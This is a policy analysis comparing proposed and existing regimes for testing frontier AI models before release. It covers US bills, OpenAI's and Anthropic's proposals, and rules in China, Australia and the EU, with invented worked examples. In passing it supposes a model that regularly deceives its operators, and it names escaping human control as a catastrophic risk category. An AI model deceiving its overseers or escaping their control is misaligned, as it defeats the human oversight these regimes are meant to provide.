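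The bill described in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) contains no safety criteria, although the article reported that it would prohibit release until a model met them. The bill bans release by developers that fail to take part or to supply what the department asks for, but doesn't mention developers whose models do badly. If the department tested a model, found that it regularly deceived its operators, and sent the developer a formal report, the developer would have met its obligations and could release the model the next day.

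Slow testing might not stop a release either. The bill doesn't say whether a developer has "participated" once it has enrolled and handed over its materials, or only when the tests are finished, so a court might have to decide.

The bill's stated purpose is to supply Congress with data for future oversight. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. It would also have to suggest options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. If Congress then passed a law that set a pass mark, the early tests might be very valuable. Otherwise, the programme would end after seven years, having protected people only through whatever developers chose to do with their reports. A further law could also be slow to pass. By June 2026 the bill itself had not moved since it was referred to a committee on the day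 it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

### OpenAI's proposal and the missed deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) recommends that the most capable models, including OpenAI's own, undergo a compulsory evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, before public release. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to disclose the findings and how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

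OpenAI's reasons have some merit. A new institution has to build expertise before it takes on large responsibilities, and the company argues that a strong system needs several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". A deadline also keeps a developer from waiting indefinitely for an office's response. The proposal would make testing compulsory only once the centre had enough capacity, and in 2026 it was far from having it.

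Khan (2026) reviews the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which shares the proposal's title. Khan argues that an evaluator who can't withhold permission is in practice a well-funded government red team with a disclosure rule. That may be enough for most risks, since a company that ignores a published warning risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit. It is weakest for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor later liability can undo one.

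In the earlier worked example, suppose a developer would act on 30 per cent of bad results if it could keep them private, and on 40 per cent if it had to publish them. With the other values unchanged, required publication would increase the harm avoided from 16 units to about 22. If officials could block the release, and did so after 90 per cent of bad results, the study would avoid about 49 units. These numbers are invented, but disclosure would have to change developers' behaviour a great deal to prevent as much harm as a veto that officials were willing to use.

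Khan's other main objection is that models are permitted automatically when the centre misses a deadline, which makes the requirement weakest when the centre has the most work. If the centre finished only two-thirds of its evaluations on time and the other models were released untested, the 22 units would fall to about 14. A developer might also benefit from submitting several versions at once, since each would take up the centre's time. Khan suggests giving the centre a limited extension instead, or matching its funding to the number of models. The redrafted permit in the invented case goes further by counting a late result as a failure.

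OpenAI proposes one consequence for frontier systems that have not been through a recognised evaluation, which is that federal agencies could not use them. This would matter to a company that sells to the government, but the evaluation need not come from CAISI, and ordinary customers could still buy an unevaluated model.

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that has a similar weakness but would give the government much more power. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that help with serious cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally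 have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government did not finish on time.

If the agency did not respond within sixty days, the product would be approved for release, whereas a similar rule in the Taranaki seabed case applied only to a monitoring plan. Sixty days would be too short for a laboratory trial with novices, so the agency might have to guess about the risk of biological weapons or let the deadline pass.

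Anthropic published its own proposal eight days after OpenAI's. As Khan describes it, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Two leading developers therefore agree that models should be tested, but publicly disagree about whether officials should be able to act on a bad result.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would combine routine private review with an emergency power. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it at or before release. Only the largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an "independent verification organization"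 licensed by the Commerce Department.

The verifier would assess the company's safety practices continuously, including its internal use of models, rather than sign off on each release. It would report to the company and the department at least every six months. It would judge models by whether their expected benefits outweigh their catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few listed ways, such as the model helping with weapons or escaping human control.

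Suppose a verifier concludes on 1 March that a model falls short of the benchmark but poses no imminent risk of serious harm, and recommends changes. The company has 14 days to describe how it has responded or plans to respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. By the end of the month, the company must send the department a summary and publish a redacted copy of the report. Missing these steps can bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The model remains on sale throughout, since an unfavourable opinion does not by itself take it off the market, although the department's future regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

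If the verifier finds an *imminent* catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. Anyone who violates an order could be fined up to $10 million a day, and could be imprisoned if the violation is deliberate.

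The verifier must meet the 72-hour referral deadline, but the Secretary is not bound by it and may decline to act. The deadline runs from when the verifier decides that a risk is imminent, not from when the danger first appears, so a verifier could spend two months deciding without breaking the rule.

The verifier has mixed incentives. The company chooses and hires it, much as pesticide makers run their own studies, although the department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules. But the verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction. A cautious verifier would therefore report every doubt. That should raise the probability of detection, but a department that receives dozens of reports that raise doubts every six months may struggle to spot the serious one.

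The bill suits known dangers better than those not yet understood. A verifier who can't estimate the probability or size of a harm can't weigh it against a model's benefits, and a harm that nobody has described is hardly "foreseeable". In the invented case, the odd notes in shared folders would probably be treated as something to monitor. The emergency power could be used only once someone could explain how the notes might kill people or cause enormous damage.

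The emergency power would still improve on what happened to Fable 5 in June. The Commerce Department would have had to state how Anthropic could get an order lifted, notify Congress within three days, and justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. A technique that exposed mostly routine repair work probably would not have met the threshold. However, the bill requires this procedure only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to use export controls if they cited foreign military intelligence, as they did in June.

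### What federal law would displace

The FRONTIER Act could also remove existing protections. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target.

OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws, and Khan had warned about its timing. If Congress overrides the state rules before the federal system works, neither will apply for a period. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has this problem because its clause on state laws would take effect on enactment, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. The largest would have up to a year after the department licensed a first verifier with room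 for a client. Developers would still have to publish reports on new models in the meantime.

The sponsors may be fixing this. On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new text was not yet public at the end of the month. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by the start of January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and seem eager to use them, but that the form of any AI law remains unclear.

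One pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require protection without a study first. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. These requirements don't depend on anyone having predicted the harm. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have applied to that attack, which came from a test of an unreleased model.

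### China and Australia

China has the clearest example of a compulsory check before release. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots offered to the Chinese public. The provider tests the model or hires a firm to do so, then submits the results. Provincial and national internet regulators review them, and the provider can't launch the service until the regulators accept the filing.

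The tests mostly concern a model's output. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines state power or "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. The provider must sample its training data as well as the model's answers. In one test, it asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. In another, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. A third test limits refusals of harmless questions to 5 per cent, which discourages providers from passing by making the model refuse everything.

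Numbers like these make it fairly clear what a provider has to achieve, which the American emergency powers of 2026 did not. But they are suited to detecting common faults. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and even a perfect score would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The requirement also does not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so it would not cover accidents inside a laboratory. China's rules therefore show that a government can require an assessment before release, but they provide little evidence about whether such an assessment would find a catastrophic risk.

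In September 2024, Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, one of which would have required developers to test their models before release and monitor them afterwards. The government's National AI Plan of December 2025 did not adopt the guardrails. It relied instead on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. As of that plan, no Australian law required developers to wait for the institute's tests before releasing a model.

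### Who can refuse a release

The table compares the main rules and proposals. It leaves out the voluntary American framework under Executive Order 14409, which requires nothing on paper.

| Rule or proposal | Must an evaluation happen? | Who performs it? | Must someone judge the risk acceptable? | Can anyone refuse release? | If it is late or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for the most capable models | The developer; the Code usually adds outsiders | Yes for companies that signed the Code, by their own criteria | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The developer risks a fine |
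| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers must publish and follow their own plans for assessing risk | The developer; Illinois adds outside audits | No | No | Penalties, up to $1 million per violation in California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, continuously, for the largest developers | A licensed private verifier | The verifier gives an opinion | The Commerce Secretary, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Up to $1 million a day; release can go ahead |
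| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Developers must join a federal testing programme | The Energy Department | No | Not because of bad results | No release without taking part; unclear if tests are slow |
| OpenAI's proposal | Yes, once CAISI has the capacity | CAISI | No | No | Release without penalty if CAISI is late |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes | The National Security Agency | In effect, through its recommendations | Generally yes, until the developer follows the recommendations | Release allowed if the government is late |
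| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for most public services | The provider, then officials | The service must meet content standards | Yes, the internet regulators | No public launch |

OpenAI's proposal and the Risk Evaluation Act require a study but give no one the power to refuse a release because of its findings. The same is true of the three state laws, under which the developer also runs the study. The FRONTIER Act is similar unless the danger is imminent, since its verifiers can otherwise only criticise a dangerous model. The American AI Security Act does allow a release to be refused because of what the study finds, but Congress could weaken the act without amending it by giving the agency too few staff to meet the deadline.

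The EU is harder to classify because its power to intervene begins after release. If the Commission acts quickly, ordering a developer to withdraw a model it hosts can still prevent most of the harm, but such an order comes too late for published weights. The Code matters more for published weights because its signatories must decide whether the risk is acceptable before they publish. Of the Western rules, the Code also comes closest to treating doubt as a reason against release, since it requires each company to leave a safety margin, although the company chooses how wide.
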